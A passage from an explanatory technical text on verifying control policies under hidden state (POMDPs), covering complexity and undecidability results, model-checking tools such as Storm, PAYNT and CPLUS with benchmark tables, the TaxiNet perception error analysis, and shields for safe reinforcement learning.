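In memory state 1 the risk x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.1x, which gives 0.111. The risks in memory state 0 follow from this value, and the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0.556 ≈ 0.106. A policy that used only the foot brake would have a risk of 0.147, and one that used only the handbrake would have a risk of 0.111. Memory helps because one failed attempt raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.53.

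The number of states in the product is at most the number of model states times the number of controller memory states. Gross's bridge model has 156,579 states, so a controller with 100 memory states would give at most about 15.7 million product states.

Neural networks with memory don't fit this scheme directly. A recurrent network stores its past as a vector of numbers, which it updates after each observation. A vector of 64 numbers with 32 bits each can take up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ values, and two different histories rarely produce exactly the same vector, so the procedure for building the chain would keep finding new pairs and would not finish in practice. A transformer instead stores a window of recent inputs, which also has far too many possible values.

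The engineer must therefore first extract a smaller controller from the network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, trained recurrent networks and passed their memory vectors through a layer that allows only a limited number of discrete values. This gave them finite-state controllers, which they combined with the POMDP and checked against the requirement. When a controller violated it, they used the model checker's diagnosis to allow more memory or to retrain the network. The proof covers only the extracted controller, and the original network may act differently after some histories, so the engineer should install the controller.

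### Searching over all policies

Before any policy exists, the engineer may want to know the lowest risk that an observation-based policy can achieve. Someone who does not trust the policy may want to know the highest risk that any such policy could cause. When the state is fully visible, both can be computed in polynomial time, for instance by linear programming, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. The computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. When the state is hidden, the two problems differ in difficulty.

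| Question about a known POMDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What is the risk of this finite-state controller? | Polynomial time in the size of the product |
| Can some policy meet a risk limit over a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can some policy stay safe with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| What is the lowest achievable risk, to within ε? | Computable |
| Is the lowest achievable risk below an exact limit? | Undecidable |
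| What is the highest possible risk, to within ε? | No algorithm exists |

A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. For EXPTIME-complete problems, exponential time is provably unavoidable. No program can solve an undecidable problem correctly for every input, although a program may still solve it for many models.

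Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in 1987. A deadline keeps the problem solvable because it limits the number of possible histories, but that number can still be very large. With four actions and ten observations, there are about 10³² histories of twenty steps.

Limiting the memory also makes the search finite. With the same four actions and ten observations, there are about 17 million deterministic controllers with two memory states and about 10¹⁶ with three. But Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol note that no general bound exists on the memory a policy needs to meet a probability limit, so nobody knows in advance when to stop adding memory states. They also note that whether such a policy exists is undecidable even when policies are restricted to finite memory.

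### Why no algorithm can approximate the highest risk

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate the maximal reachability probability of every POMDP to within 1/3. Their proof builds on 1989 work by Condon and Lipton and uses probabilistic automata, which are POMDPs that always produce the same observation. These observations give no information about the state, so a deterministic policy is just a fixed list of actions, called a word.

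For any ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can always tell whether some word reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε or every word reaches it with probability at most ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. An algorithm that approximated the supremum of these probabilities over all words to within 0.49 could distinguish the two cases for small ε, so no such algorithm exists. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee appreciably better on all POMDPs.

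The proof turns a computer program into an automaton that checks transcripts. Each action writes one symbol, and the policy must repeatedly write out a complete run of the program, ending in a halt. Random checks take place in the hidden state, where the policy can't observe them. A program's memory can be stored as a few counters, so the main check is whether the policy has copied a number correctly from one line, with n marks, to the next, with m.

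The automaton has too few states to count the marks, but it can toss coins. It tests each of the two numbers, n and m, separately by tossing two coins per mark, and a test succeeds if every toss is heads. The separate tests succeed with probabilities 4⁻ⁿ and 4⁻ᵐ. The automaton also runs two joint tests, each with one coin per mark across both numbers, and each succeeds with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾. If n = m, all four probabilities are equal. If n = 3 and m = 4, the probabilities add up to 5/256 for the separate tests and 4/256 for the joint ones. With four times as many coins per mark, the separate tests together become about eight times as likely to succeed as the joint ones. The automaton can therefore detect a false copy by repeating the tests many times and seeing which kind succeeds first. For each test, it only has to remember whether every toss so far was heads.

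If the program halts, a policy that keeps writing the true transcript reaches the target with high probability. If the program never halts, every transcript that ends in a halt contains an error, and the checks almost always catch the error. An algorithm that approximated the best probability of reaching the target could therefore decide which programs halt, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The successful tests are extremely rare for long transcripts, so the policy may need an enormous number of repetitions. A deadline rules this out, so the problem with a deadline remains computable.

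When the target is a crash, lower bounds on the highest risk can be computed. Fijalkow and colleagues show that a policy can come within any chosen ε of the maximum risk by copying a near-optimal policy for enough steps and then acting arbitrarily. A search over longer and longer horizons will therefore eventually find a policy almost as dangerous as the worst one, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because no procedure gives upper bounds that always converge to the true value. The highest risk among policies that see the full state is still a valid upper bound, but it can be very loose, as in the Crypt benchmark.

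### Why the lowest risk is easier

Whether some policy can avoid failure altogether depends only on the belief support. An algorithm can check this by deleting every support that contains an unsafe state, then repeatedly deleting supports in which every action might lead to a deleted one. If the initial support remains, some policy stays safe forever. A POMDP with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, which is about a million for twenty states and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

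This check, like a proof that the unsafe states are unreachable, does not depend on the exact transition probabilities. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol stress this advantage.

A positive lowest risk is harder to compute, but an algorithm can approximate it in every POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues credit this result to *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, a 2025 book chapter by Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues. *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (2020) had developed the underlying method for MDPs with infinitely many states, and the beliefs of a POMDP form such an MDP.

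The algorithm explores beliefs forward from the initial one and needs a rule for stopping. Waiting until the policy is certainly safe does not work. In an example by Bertrand and colleagues, a run may be in a state that is safe forever or in one that can still lead to failure, and both states keep producing the same signal. After n such signals, the probability of the dangerous state is 2/(3ⁿ + 1), which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.071 and so on but never reaches zero.

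The algorithm instead stops when the belief gives probability at least 1 − ε to a set of states from which a single policy can avoid failure forever. It counts the remaining risk as zero, which is wrong by at most ε. With ε = 1/8, it stops in the example after the third signal. From every other belief, any policy will fail with at least some fixed probability β. A run that never reached a stopping belief would face this risk repeatedly and so fail with probability 1. Almost every run therefore ends in failure or at a stopping belief, and the upper and lower bounds on the lowest risk meet. The same argument fails for the highest risk because a policy meant to reach the target can delay the decision indefinitely, as the transcript-writing policy does.

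The computation is possible in principle but may not be practical. For five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees a β of only about 10⁻¹⁷³, though particular models may do far better than this worst case.

No general algorithm can decide whether the lowest risk is above or below the limit of 0.05 when the two are extremely close. This matters little to an engineer who leaves a margin, because an approximation to within 0.001 settles every case in which the lowest risk differs from the limit by more than 0.001.

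Another way to search for safe policies is to use a planner for discounted rewards. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that discounted rewards can approximate a safety objective as closely as desired, though they can't represent it exactly. Suppose a policy earns 1 − γ for every safe step, where γ is the discount factor. A run that never fails earns a discounted total of 1, while one that fails after 500 steps earns 0.993 if γ = 0.99 but only 0.005 if γ = 0.99999. A discount factor close enough to 1 therefore keeps the planner from neglecting late crashes, but it requires a much longer planning horizon.

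### Models that sometimes reveal the state

Undecidability applies to algorithms that must handle every POMDP, so researchers have looked for restricted classes in which the highest reachability probability can be approximated. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, attribute the difficulty to information loss that accumulates without limit. In a revealing POMDP, whenever the system enters a state, there is a positive probability of a signal that identifies that state beyond doubt. (They call this version "strongly revealing". A weaker version only requires that the signals pin down the state again and again, as in a system with observable resets.)

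*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exponential time is enough to approximate the highest reachability probability in this class of POMDPs. Each revelation reduces the belief to a single state, and a long enough finite horizon then gives that probability to within ε.

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) points out that sensors that report either the exact value or nothing fit this class. If ten sensors cover all the variables and each fails independently half the time, all ten report with probability 1/1024 per step, which is enough. A factory whose wireless sensors drop messages could fit. A camera that may mistake one object for another doesn't, because no single reading rules out the alternatives. A car with a brake fault that no sensor ever reports doesn't fit either.

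The class can still be useful for a model outside it. Suppose the engineer adds an imaginary signal that reveals the state with a small probability at each step. A policy may ignore the signal, so the highest risk in the altered model is a valid upper bound for the original. This bound may be tighter than the one computed as if the state were fully visible. For some models, though, it must stay well above the true value however rare the signal is. Otherwise the upper and lower bounds would always converge, which would contradict the theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon. This method is invalid for the lowest risk, because a policy might achieve that risk only by using the imaginary signal.

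### Models in which knowledge is never lost

Fijalkow and colleagues define a posterior-deterministic POMDP as one in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Transitions may still be random, but the observation must then identify which of the possible next states has occurred. The belief support therefore never grows, and once the state is known, it stays known. The observations need not reveal the state in the first place.

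The car with the hidden brake fault belongs to this class, because the fault never changes during a drive and the policy observes whether the car is rolling, has stopped or has crashed. A treatment model for patients with an unknown but permanent genetic trait also belongs to it, if the doctor can observe the rest of their condition.

A bridge with invisible corrosion fails the condition if the corrosion grows at random, because an inspection may give the same rating whether or not the corrosion has advanced. The corridor robot also fails it, because when the robot tries to move east from cell 1, it may end up in cell 2 or stay where it is, and the two cells look alike. Delayed observations usually violate the condition too, but a model with a constant delay reduces to an MDP with a larger state, so it needs no special algorithm.

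For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the highest reachability probability to any accuracy. The hard case is a run that can stay among the same belief supports forever. If the observations then differ statistically between the possible states, a policy that waits long enough can learn which group of states it is in, and the algorithm splits the problem accordingly. Otherwise, only finitely many beliefs can occur, and the algorithm can examine the ways out of each. The algorithm's worst-case running time is triply exponential, and Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether a faster one exists.

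### One of several known environments

Sometimes the engineer can list the possible environments but doesn't know which one the policy will run in. A multiple-environment MDP models this situation as several MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them applies throughout the run, and the policy observes the state but not which MDP it is in. The usual aim is a single policy that performs well in the worst environment, which doesn't require estimating how likely each environment is. If such estimates are available and the goal is good average performance, the model becomes a posterior-deterministic POMDP.

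*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with a card game. Someone removes one card from a deck of 52, and the player must name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1. If someone instead adds a duplicate of one card, the player can sample many times and name the card seen most often. More samples bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired, but it never reaches 1.

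Randomness is also useful when the aim is to do well in the worst case. Suppose a policy must choose between two doors, and the right door depends on the environment, but the policy has no clue which environment it is in. Always choosing the same door has a worst-case success probability of 0, while tossing a coin has one of 0.5. In a POMDP, however, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a random one.

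Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a policy can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. They also give an algorithm that approximates the best worst-case probability of success, though it may need doubly exponential memory.

The true environment must stay the same throughout a run. This holds in conservation biology, where managers of a wild population may have several rival models of how it responds to their measures, one of which is correct throughout. It does not hold for a brake fault that can appear halfway through a drive. The true environment must also be on the list. If the task were instead to name a card missing from the deck, the strategy for the duplicate card would lose every time, because it never names a card it hasn't seen.

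## How model checkers for hidden state perform on benchmarks

No program can approximate the highest risk of every POMDP, but an engineer only needs one that works on their particular model. Several research groups maintain such programs and test them on shared collections of small models. The programs solve some of these models in seconds, but there are others that none of them can solve.

### The belief MDP

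Most of the programs work on the belief MDP, the fully observable MDP whose states are the POMDP's beliefs. After each action, the belief MDP moves to the belief updated for the observation received, with the probability of that observation. The highest probability of reaching a target state in this MDP equals the highest that an observation-based policy can achieve in the POMDP.

If only finitely many beliefs can occur, an ordinary model checker can solve the belief MDP exactly, but usually there are infinitely many. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives an example with three states, two of which, s₀ and s₁, look alike. Action α moves the system from s₀ to s₁ with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. After n uses of α from s₀, the belief gives s₀ a probability of (1/2)ⁿ, which is different for every n, so the belief MDP is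 infinite. A POMDP without cycles always has a finite belief MDP, though it can be exponentially large.

The number of states in a POMDP is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. In 2020, Bork and colleagues solved a version of the security benchmark Crypt with about 70,000 states and 6,678 observations in 8.5 seconds, because only about 20,000 beliefs can occur. A POMDP for a robot on a four-by-four grid, where moves fail with probability 0.1, has only 17 states and four observations, but its belief MDP is infinite. Storm explored about two million beliefs in 164 seconds to show that the robot's best chance of reaching its target is at most 0.94. The best policy it found achieves 0.93.

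### Upper bounds from a grid of beliefs

A tool can make an infinite belief MDP finite by keeping only a grid of beliefs. At resolution η, the grid contains the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/η. When a transition leads to a belief off the grid, the tool replaces that belief with a random choice among neighbouring grid points, weighted so that their average is the original belief. Suppose two states look alike and the belief gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. At resolution 2, the neighbours are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Their weights are 1/3 and 2/3, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

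This replacement cannot lower the highest reachability probability, because that probability is a convex function of the belief. For a fixed plan that lists an action for every sequence of observations over the next n steps, the probability of success is the belief-weighted average of its probabilities from the individual states, so it is linear in the belief. The best plan gives the maximum of many linear functions, which is convex, and the limit as n grows is also convex. A convex function's value at an average of points is at most the average of its values at those points. In effect, the random choice gives the policy extra information about the hidden state, which the policy can ignore.

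The grid grows quickly with the number of states that look alike. At resolution 12, three such states need 91 grid points and ten need 293,930. PRISM, a widely used older model checker, applies one resolution everywhere. Storm generates grid points only when the exploration reaches them and can use a different resolution for each observation. After each check, it refines the grid for observations whose beliefs lie far from their neighbours, explores some beliefs that it had cut off, and checks again. On the 17-state robot, PRISM could only bound the answer between 0.21 and 1 at resolution 4, and at resolution 12 it ran out of memory at 32 GB.

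### Lower bounds from a partial unfolding

A lower bound needs a different method, because convexity gives an inequality in the wrong direction. Storm unfolds the belief MDP from the initial belief and stops after a set number of beliefs. At each belief where it stops, called a cut-off, it assumes that a simple known policy takes over. It computes that policy's value once for every true state and averages the values, weighted by the belief. A policy can achieve the bound by following the best actions in the explored part and then switching to the simple policy, so the bound is sound.

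In the three-state example, suppose Storm stops unfolding after two uses of α, when the belief is (1/4, 3/4), and the simple policy then takes β. The lower bound on the expected reward is 0.75. Unfolding one more step raises it to 0.875, and further steps bring it as close as desired to the true value of 1.

Belief clipping limits the unfolding by moving a belief to a nearby grid point and subtracting a penalty. For example, the belief (0.26, 0.74) equals 0.987 times the grid point (0.25, 0.75) plus 0.013 times a belief that is certain of the first state. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 from the grid point succeeds with probability at least 0.987 × 0.9 ≈ 0.888 from the original belief. Storm finds the smallest such shift by solving an optimisation problem with integer variables, which takes a lot of computation.

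In the 2022 experiments by Bork and colleagues, cut-offs alone took little computation and often gave tight bounds on models with up to tens of thousands of states. Most lower bounds were within 10% of the best known upper bounds. Clipping is useful less often. In *Search and Explore* (2023), Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues found that it helped on only one of the models they tested, the rock-collecting task Rocks. On Rocks, Storm with clipping found the optimal value of 20 (lower is better) in ten seconds, while a one-second run without clipping found only 38.

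### How far apart the bounds stay

The true value always lies between the two bounds, which sometimes meet. In March 2026, Volk and colleagues modeled the Orchard game both as an MDP and as a POMDP with 22,469 states and 546 observations. For the POMDP, Storm's bounds agreed to at least five digits and matched the MDP's value. Because the players can count the fruit, every reachable belief assigns probability 1 to a single state. In the version where fruit is secretly stolen, the belief spreads over several states. The bounds still met, but the POMDP took much longer to verify than the MDP.

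The refuelling task shows how the gap can grow as the model gets larger. The first three rows of the table come from the 2020 experiments by Bork and colleagues, and the last from the 2023 work by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Each value is a probability of reaching the target without running out of energy.

| States | Observations | Best policy found | Upper bound for all observation-based policies |
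|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 470 | 66 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 892 | 84 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 6,834 | 174 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

For the smallest version, Storm's refinement loop needed about 20,000 beliefs and less than a minute. For the 470-state version, it ran out of memory after reaching an upper bound of 0.58 on the probability that the vehicle arrives, so it could not determine whether any policy achieves at least 0.5. Three years later, newer tools found no policy with an arrival probability above 0.45. For the largest version, the bounds are so wide that the best policy could usually fail or almost always succeed.

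More computing time doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes a friendly competition that gave each tool one hour and 32 GB of memory. On a version of the refuelling task, Storm ran out of memory at grid resolutions above 5, and beyond a certain size, larger unfoldings no longer improved its lower bound. On a small grid model, PRISM failed at resolutions above 11. The organisers ran the tools with default settings on different models, so the results do not rank them. They described tool support for POMDPs and other advanced models as "in its infancy".

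When the engineer wants the lowest achievable risk, the bounds reverse, so any policy found gives an upper bound and the grid gives a lower bound.

### Searching for a controller directly

PAYNT, a tool from Brno University of Technology and its partners, searches for a finite-state controller with a given number of memory states instead of building the belief MDP. Checking every controller separately would take too long, so PAYNT combines a whole family of them into one MDP. This MDP can follow a different controller from the family at each step, so its best value is at least as good as that of every member. If this value does not beat the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the family. Otherwise, it splits the family and repeats the check on each part. After searching one memory size, it moves on to a larger one.

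In an example by Andriushchenko and colleagues, PAYNT needed only 545 calls to the model checker to choose among about 20 billion controllers. Storm's belief method solves the same example easily, because the example's belief MDP has only nine states. PAYNT does better on another example, where the best policy repeats one action forever and reaches the target in four steps on average. PAYNT finds this policy in under a second, while Storm unfolds 1,000 beliefs and still produces a slightly worse policy that takes about 4.1 steps.

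PAYNT's main weakness is searching for controllers with many memory states. In the tool competition reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a little memory greatly improved its controllers on a four-by-four robot grid, but more memory added little. Every search for a controller with more than five memory states exceeded the one-hour limit. PAYNT also cannot rule out a better policy outside the sizes it has searched.

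SAYNT, the subject of the 2023 paper, alternates between PAYNT and Storm. By default, PAYNT searches for 60 seconds, then Storm explores beliefs for 10. Storm uses PAYNT's controller at its cut-offs, which raises the lower bound. PAYNT uses Storm's policy to decide which actions to try first and how much memory each observation may need. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave each tool 15 minutes, one processor core and 64 GB of memory.

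| Model | States | Observations | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success probability | about 13,000 | 3,195 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 | at most 0.99 |
| Refuel, success probability | 6,834 | 174 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | at most 0.99 |
| Lanes+, expected steps | 2,741 | 11 | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 | at least 4,805 |

On Lanes+, SAYNT's result equals the known limit, so it is optimal. However, this model was built for the paper from pieces that are hard for either PAYNT or Storm. The comparison also leaves out models that one of those tools solves within seconds, so it indicates how much SAYNT helps on hard models rather than typical ones. On many models the gain was only a few percent. The better controllers can also be much larger. The optimal one for Lanes+ has about 8,100 table entries, while a controller with 34 entries needs 6,591 steps.

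A newer method also discards many candidates at once, but handles more general requirements. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), Heck, Macák and colleagues use a logic solver to fix some of a policy's choices and Storm to check whether any way of completing them could still succeed. If not, the solver rejects all the completions together. An engineer can require the policy to act identically in states that look alike and to meet its limit in every environment on a list. In tests on a few hundred benchmarks, the method solved many that earlier tools could not.

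### Learning a controller from a planner

Simulation-based planners can handle larger POMDPs than model checkers can, but they give no guarantee. CPLUS, which *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* introduced in May 2026, uses such a planner to propose a controller and Storm to check it.

1. The planner, DESPOT, simulates the POMDP and recommends an action after each of a few histories.
2. An automata-learning algorithm based on L* groups histories that seem to call for the same future behaviour. The groups become the memory states of a controller.
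3. Storm checks the controller on the POMDP. If it meets the safety limit, CPLUS returns it.
4. If it doesn't, Storm lists unsafe runs whose total probability breaks the limit. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, adds this information to its table and returns to step 2. If it finds no such point, it gives up.

Suppose a robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. It sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The first controller always moves right. Storm finds that four successful moves, which have probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, take the robot off the grid. The next controller has four memory states and moves right three times, then up and down between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

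CPLUS can consider only finite-state controllers because if any policy stays safe with probability above a given limit, some finite-state controller does too. The proof resembles the argument for approximating the lowest risk. The controller copies the policy for enough steps and, once it reaches a belief from which failure can be avoided with certainty, switches to a finite-memory policy that stays safe. The theorem does not bound the number of steps needed, so the controller may need far more memory than any tool's search can cover.

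Each run had a 600-second limit. In the grid worlds, a robot had to avoid randomly placed holes without being able to tell safe cells apart. The card tasks are small versions of the game with a removed or duplicated card, and the limit for a five-card deck is ten steps. The CPLUS times in the table are for a variant that uses a policy from Storm instead of DESPOT.

| Task and required probability | Storm's belief method | PAYNT | CPLUS |
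|---|---|---|---|
| 20 grid worlds of 25 to 400 cells, 0.5 | solved none | solved 19 | solved 8 |
| Hallway with 154 states, 0.99 | 1 s | no controller | 23 s |
| Five-card deck, one removed, 0.5 | 8 s | no controller | 16 s |
| Five-card deck, one duplicated, 0.5 | 93 s | no controller | no controller |

Storm explored an average of 3.2 to 17.8 million beliefs per grid world but could not guarantee any positive probability of staying safe. The simple policies it used after cutting off exploration could not ensure safety. PAYNT did well because a controller with a single memory state is usually enough in these worlds. In the hallway, the robot needs a large memory because it has to count 50 steps to the right, and CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states there. In the last task, the best policy Storm found succeeds with probability 0.51, just above the required 0.5.

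No tool was best on every task, and *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* recommends running several. The grid-world requirements are very weak for a safety task, because a robot that falls into a hole in almost half of its runs would meet the stricter of the two limits tested. DESPOT ran with a discount factor of 0.95, so a failure after 50 steps counted only about 8% as much as an immediate one. Storm's check catches any unsafe controller that results, but CPLUS may then fail to find a safe one.

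### From benchmark models to trained networks

All these results are for models assumed to be correct. The benchmarks are mostly small, hand-written models of puzzles, grids and protocols, and even these can contain mistakes. Bork and colleagues changed Crypt and a maze benchmark because the original versions contained a modelling error, though a model checker would have given precise answers for those versions too.

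Most of the runs also construct a policy, but an engineer with a trained network already has one. In the drone task, SAYNT's 0.96 is the success probability of the controller it built, and a network trained for the same task could do much worse. The results that apply to trained networks are upper bounds on the probability of a bad event. In the large version of Crypt, no observation-based attacker can succeed with probability above 0.2, including one that uses a neural network with memory.

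Applying these methods to a network that receives camera images would require a set of observations much smaller than the set of possible images. The largest benchmark in the 2020 experiments has about 20,000 observations, and CPLUS struggles with far fewer because its table needs entries for each one. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. An engineer therefore has to group the images into a few categories, such as "obstacle ahead" and "path clear", and estimate how often the network assigns an image to the wrong one.

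## Simulation studies of shields and imperfect perception

Researchers have built such an error table for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, the network estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading angle. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

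### An error table in place of a camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to compute the probability that the plane breaks either limit. The network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, and nobody has a model of every image the camera might take. They therefore replaced the camera and the network with a perception model.

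1. Divide the plane's position into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right).
2. Run the network on labelled images and count how often it reports each class for each true class.
3. Divide each count by the number of images in the true class.
4. Combine these error rates with a model of the controller and the plane's movement. The result is a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse in the usual way.

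The test set contained 11,108 images. The counts for the heading give these rates:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network reported the correct heading for 70% of the images and the correct position for 62%. It put the plane on the wrong side of the line in only eight images, but it reported a rightward heading as leftward in 211.

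Two misreadings can make the plane break the heading limit. Suppose the plane starts on the line and heads straight. If the network outputs "left", which has probability 0.304, the controller normally turns the plane right. The plane is now to the right of the line and heading right. If the network outputs "left" again, which now has probability 0.107, and also places the plane on the centre line, the controller turns it further right and the heading exceeds 35 degrees. Once position errors are included, the published rates give a probability of about 0.0098 that the plane breaks the limit within the controller's first two decisions. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

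Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard. From 5,554 separate images, they extracted rules that use the activity of certain neurons to identify images on which the network tends to be wrong by more than a metre or five degrees. When an image matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Among those, the network gave the correct heading 76% of the time and reported a right heading as left at a rate of 0.048, down from 0.107 without the guard. The risk in the first two decisions falls to about 0.0043, less than half its previous value.

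### Misreadings that persist

The analysis assumes that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it. The Markov chain makes a stronger assumption, that each misreading depends only on the plane's current position and heading. Fog, glare and a dirty lens last for many images, so they are hidden state.

Suppose a low sun makes the network report "left" whatever the true heading, and the sun is in view during 10.7% of runs. The sun would then account for every right heading that the network reported as left, and the error table would not change. But both misreadings in the example would happen together whenever the sun is in view, so their joint probability would be 0.107 instead of 0.304 × 0.107 ≈ 0.033. The risk in the first two decisions would rise from about 1% to about 3%.

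A hidden condition that persists from image to image also undermines the guard, as the hidden brake fault undermined repeated braking. If each image fails the check independently with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if one run in a hundred takes place in fog that makes every image fail, the system aborts in at least 1% of runs.

A larger test set would not reveal the problem, because the table doesn't record the order in which the camera took the images. An engineer who suspects that the sun affects the errors can count them separately for images with and without the sun, and add a variable for the sun to the chain.

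More images reduce sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the image counts into confidence intervals for the failure probability, but FACT could not analyze more than four steps within two hours. To reach four steps, they left out every misreading that had never occurred in the data, which is a little optimistic. For example, none of the 2,101 left headings was misread as "right", but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%.

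### A shield that ignores probabilities

The TaxiNet chain describes one fixed controller. A policy that is still learning keeps changing and tries actions at random, so it needs a shield that works for any policy. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built such a shield from the belief support. The engineer must specify which transitions and observations are possible, but need not specify how likely they are.

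1. Before training, find the winning supports. From these, some policy avoids the unsafe states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability 1.
2. Start the run with the set of possible initial states as the support.
3. For each action, work out every support that could follow, one for each possible observation. Permit the action only if all of these supports are winning.
4. Let the policy choose a permitted action. Replace each state in the support by all its possible successors, delete those that could not have produced the new observation, and return to step 3.

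Suppose a staircase replaces the wall west of cell 1 in the earlier corridor example, where the robot may be in cell 1, 2 or 4. If moves never fail, the shield permits "east" and blocks "west", even if the probability of cell 1 is one in a million. If moves can go the wrong way, as in the original example, the robot may also fall when it tries to go east from cell 1. No action is then safe in cell 1, so no support that contains it is winning, and the shield cannot permit any action.

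The shield's guarantee, like others proved using only belief supports, does not depend on the exact probabilities. If the only requirement is to avoid unsafe states, the guarantee also holds when the model contains transitions that never occur in reality. Persistent misreadings do not break it either, provided the model lists each one as possible, because the true state then always stays in the support.

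Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states, in which a robot had to avoid traps, keep away from patrols, intercept another robot, manage its fuel or collect rocks. Computing a shield took between two seconds and about three minutes. They trained policies with five learning algorithms. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and for one algorithm, REINFORCE, they published the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

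| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually faded out | 27 | 5 |

In the last row, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0, so the policy sometimes received the penalty for an unsafe action. This greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The abstract's claim that the agents "remain safe" once the shield is off is too strong. The proof covers the policy and the shield together, so it no longer applies once the shield is removed, however well the policy has learned to imitate it.

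The shield often sped up learning because runs no longer ended early in a crash. In the trap maze, Obstacle, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a random policy with the shield reached the exit after about 47. Giving the policy the belief support as an extra input, without a shield, helped less. In one such run, the learned policy moved south because its estimated reward was higher there. One of its possible positions had a trap to the south, and the policy hit it.

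However, Carr and colleagues found that unshielded policies did better in the fuel task when episodes were very short. They often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shield made the robot turn back to recharge. The shielded policies caught up when episodes were longer.

### Splitting a large shield

The number of possible supports roughly doubles with each additional state, so a single shield soon requires too much computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Every part also includes the states just across its border, which serve as end points. At run time, the robot may take an action only if all the shields permit it.

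The table compares the largest models that each method handled in their timing tests.

| Task | Single shield | Split shield |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states, 6,314 s | 401 states, 1,605 s |
| Refuel | 1,201 states, 816 s | 4,609 states, 860 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 states, 1,861 s | 49,235 states, 4,601 s |

Their avoidance theorem guarantees that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but the robot can still be left with no permitted action. This may happen when one part's shield lets the robot cross a border into a position where the next part's shield blocks every move. For tasks with a goal, they therefore link the parts into a route towards the goal and start each shield from a deliberately large set of possible entry states.

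### Confidence intervals and sets of beliefs

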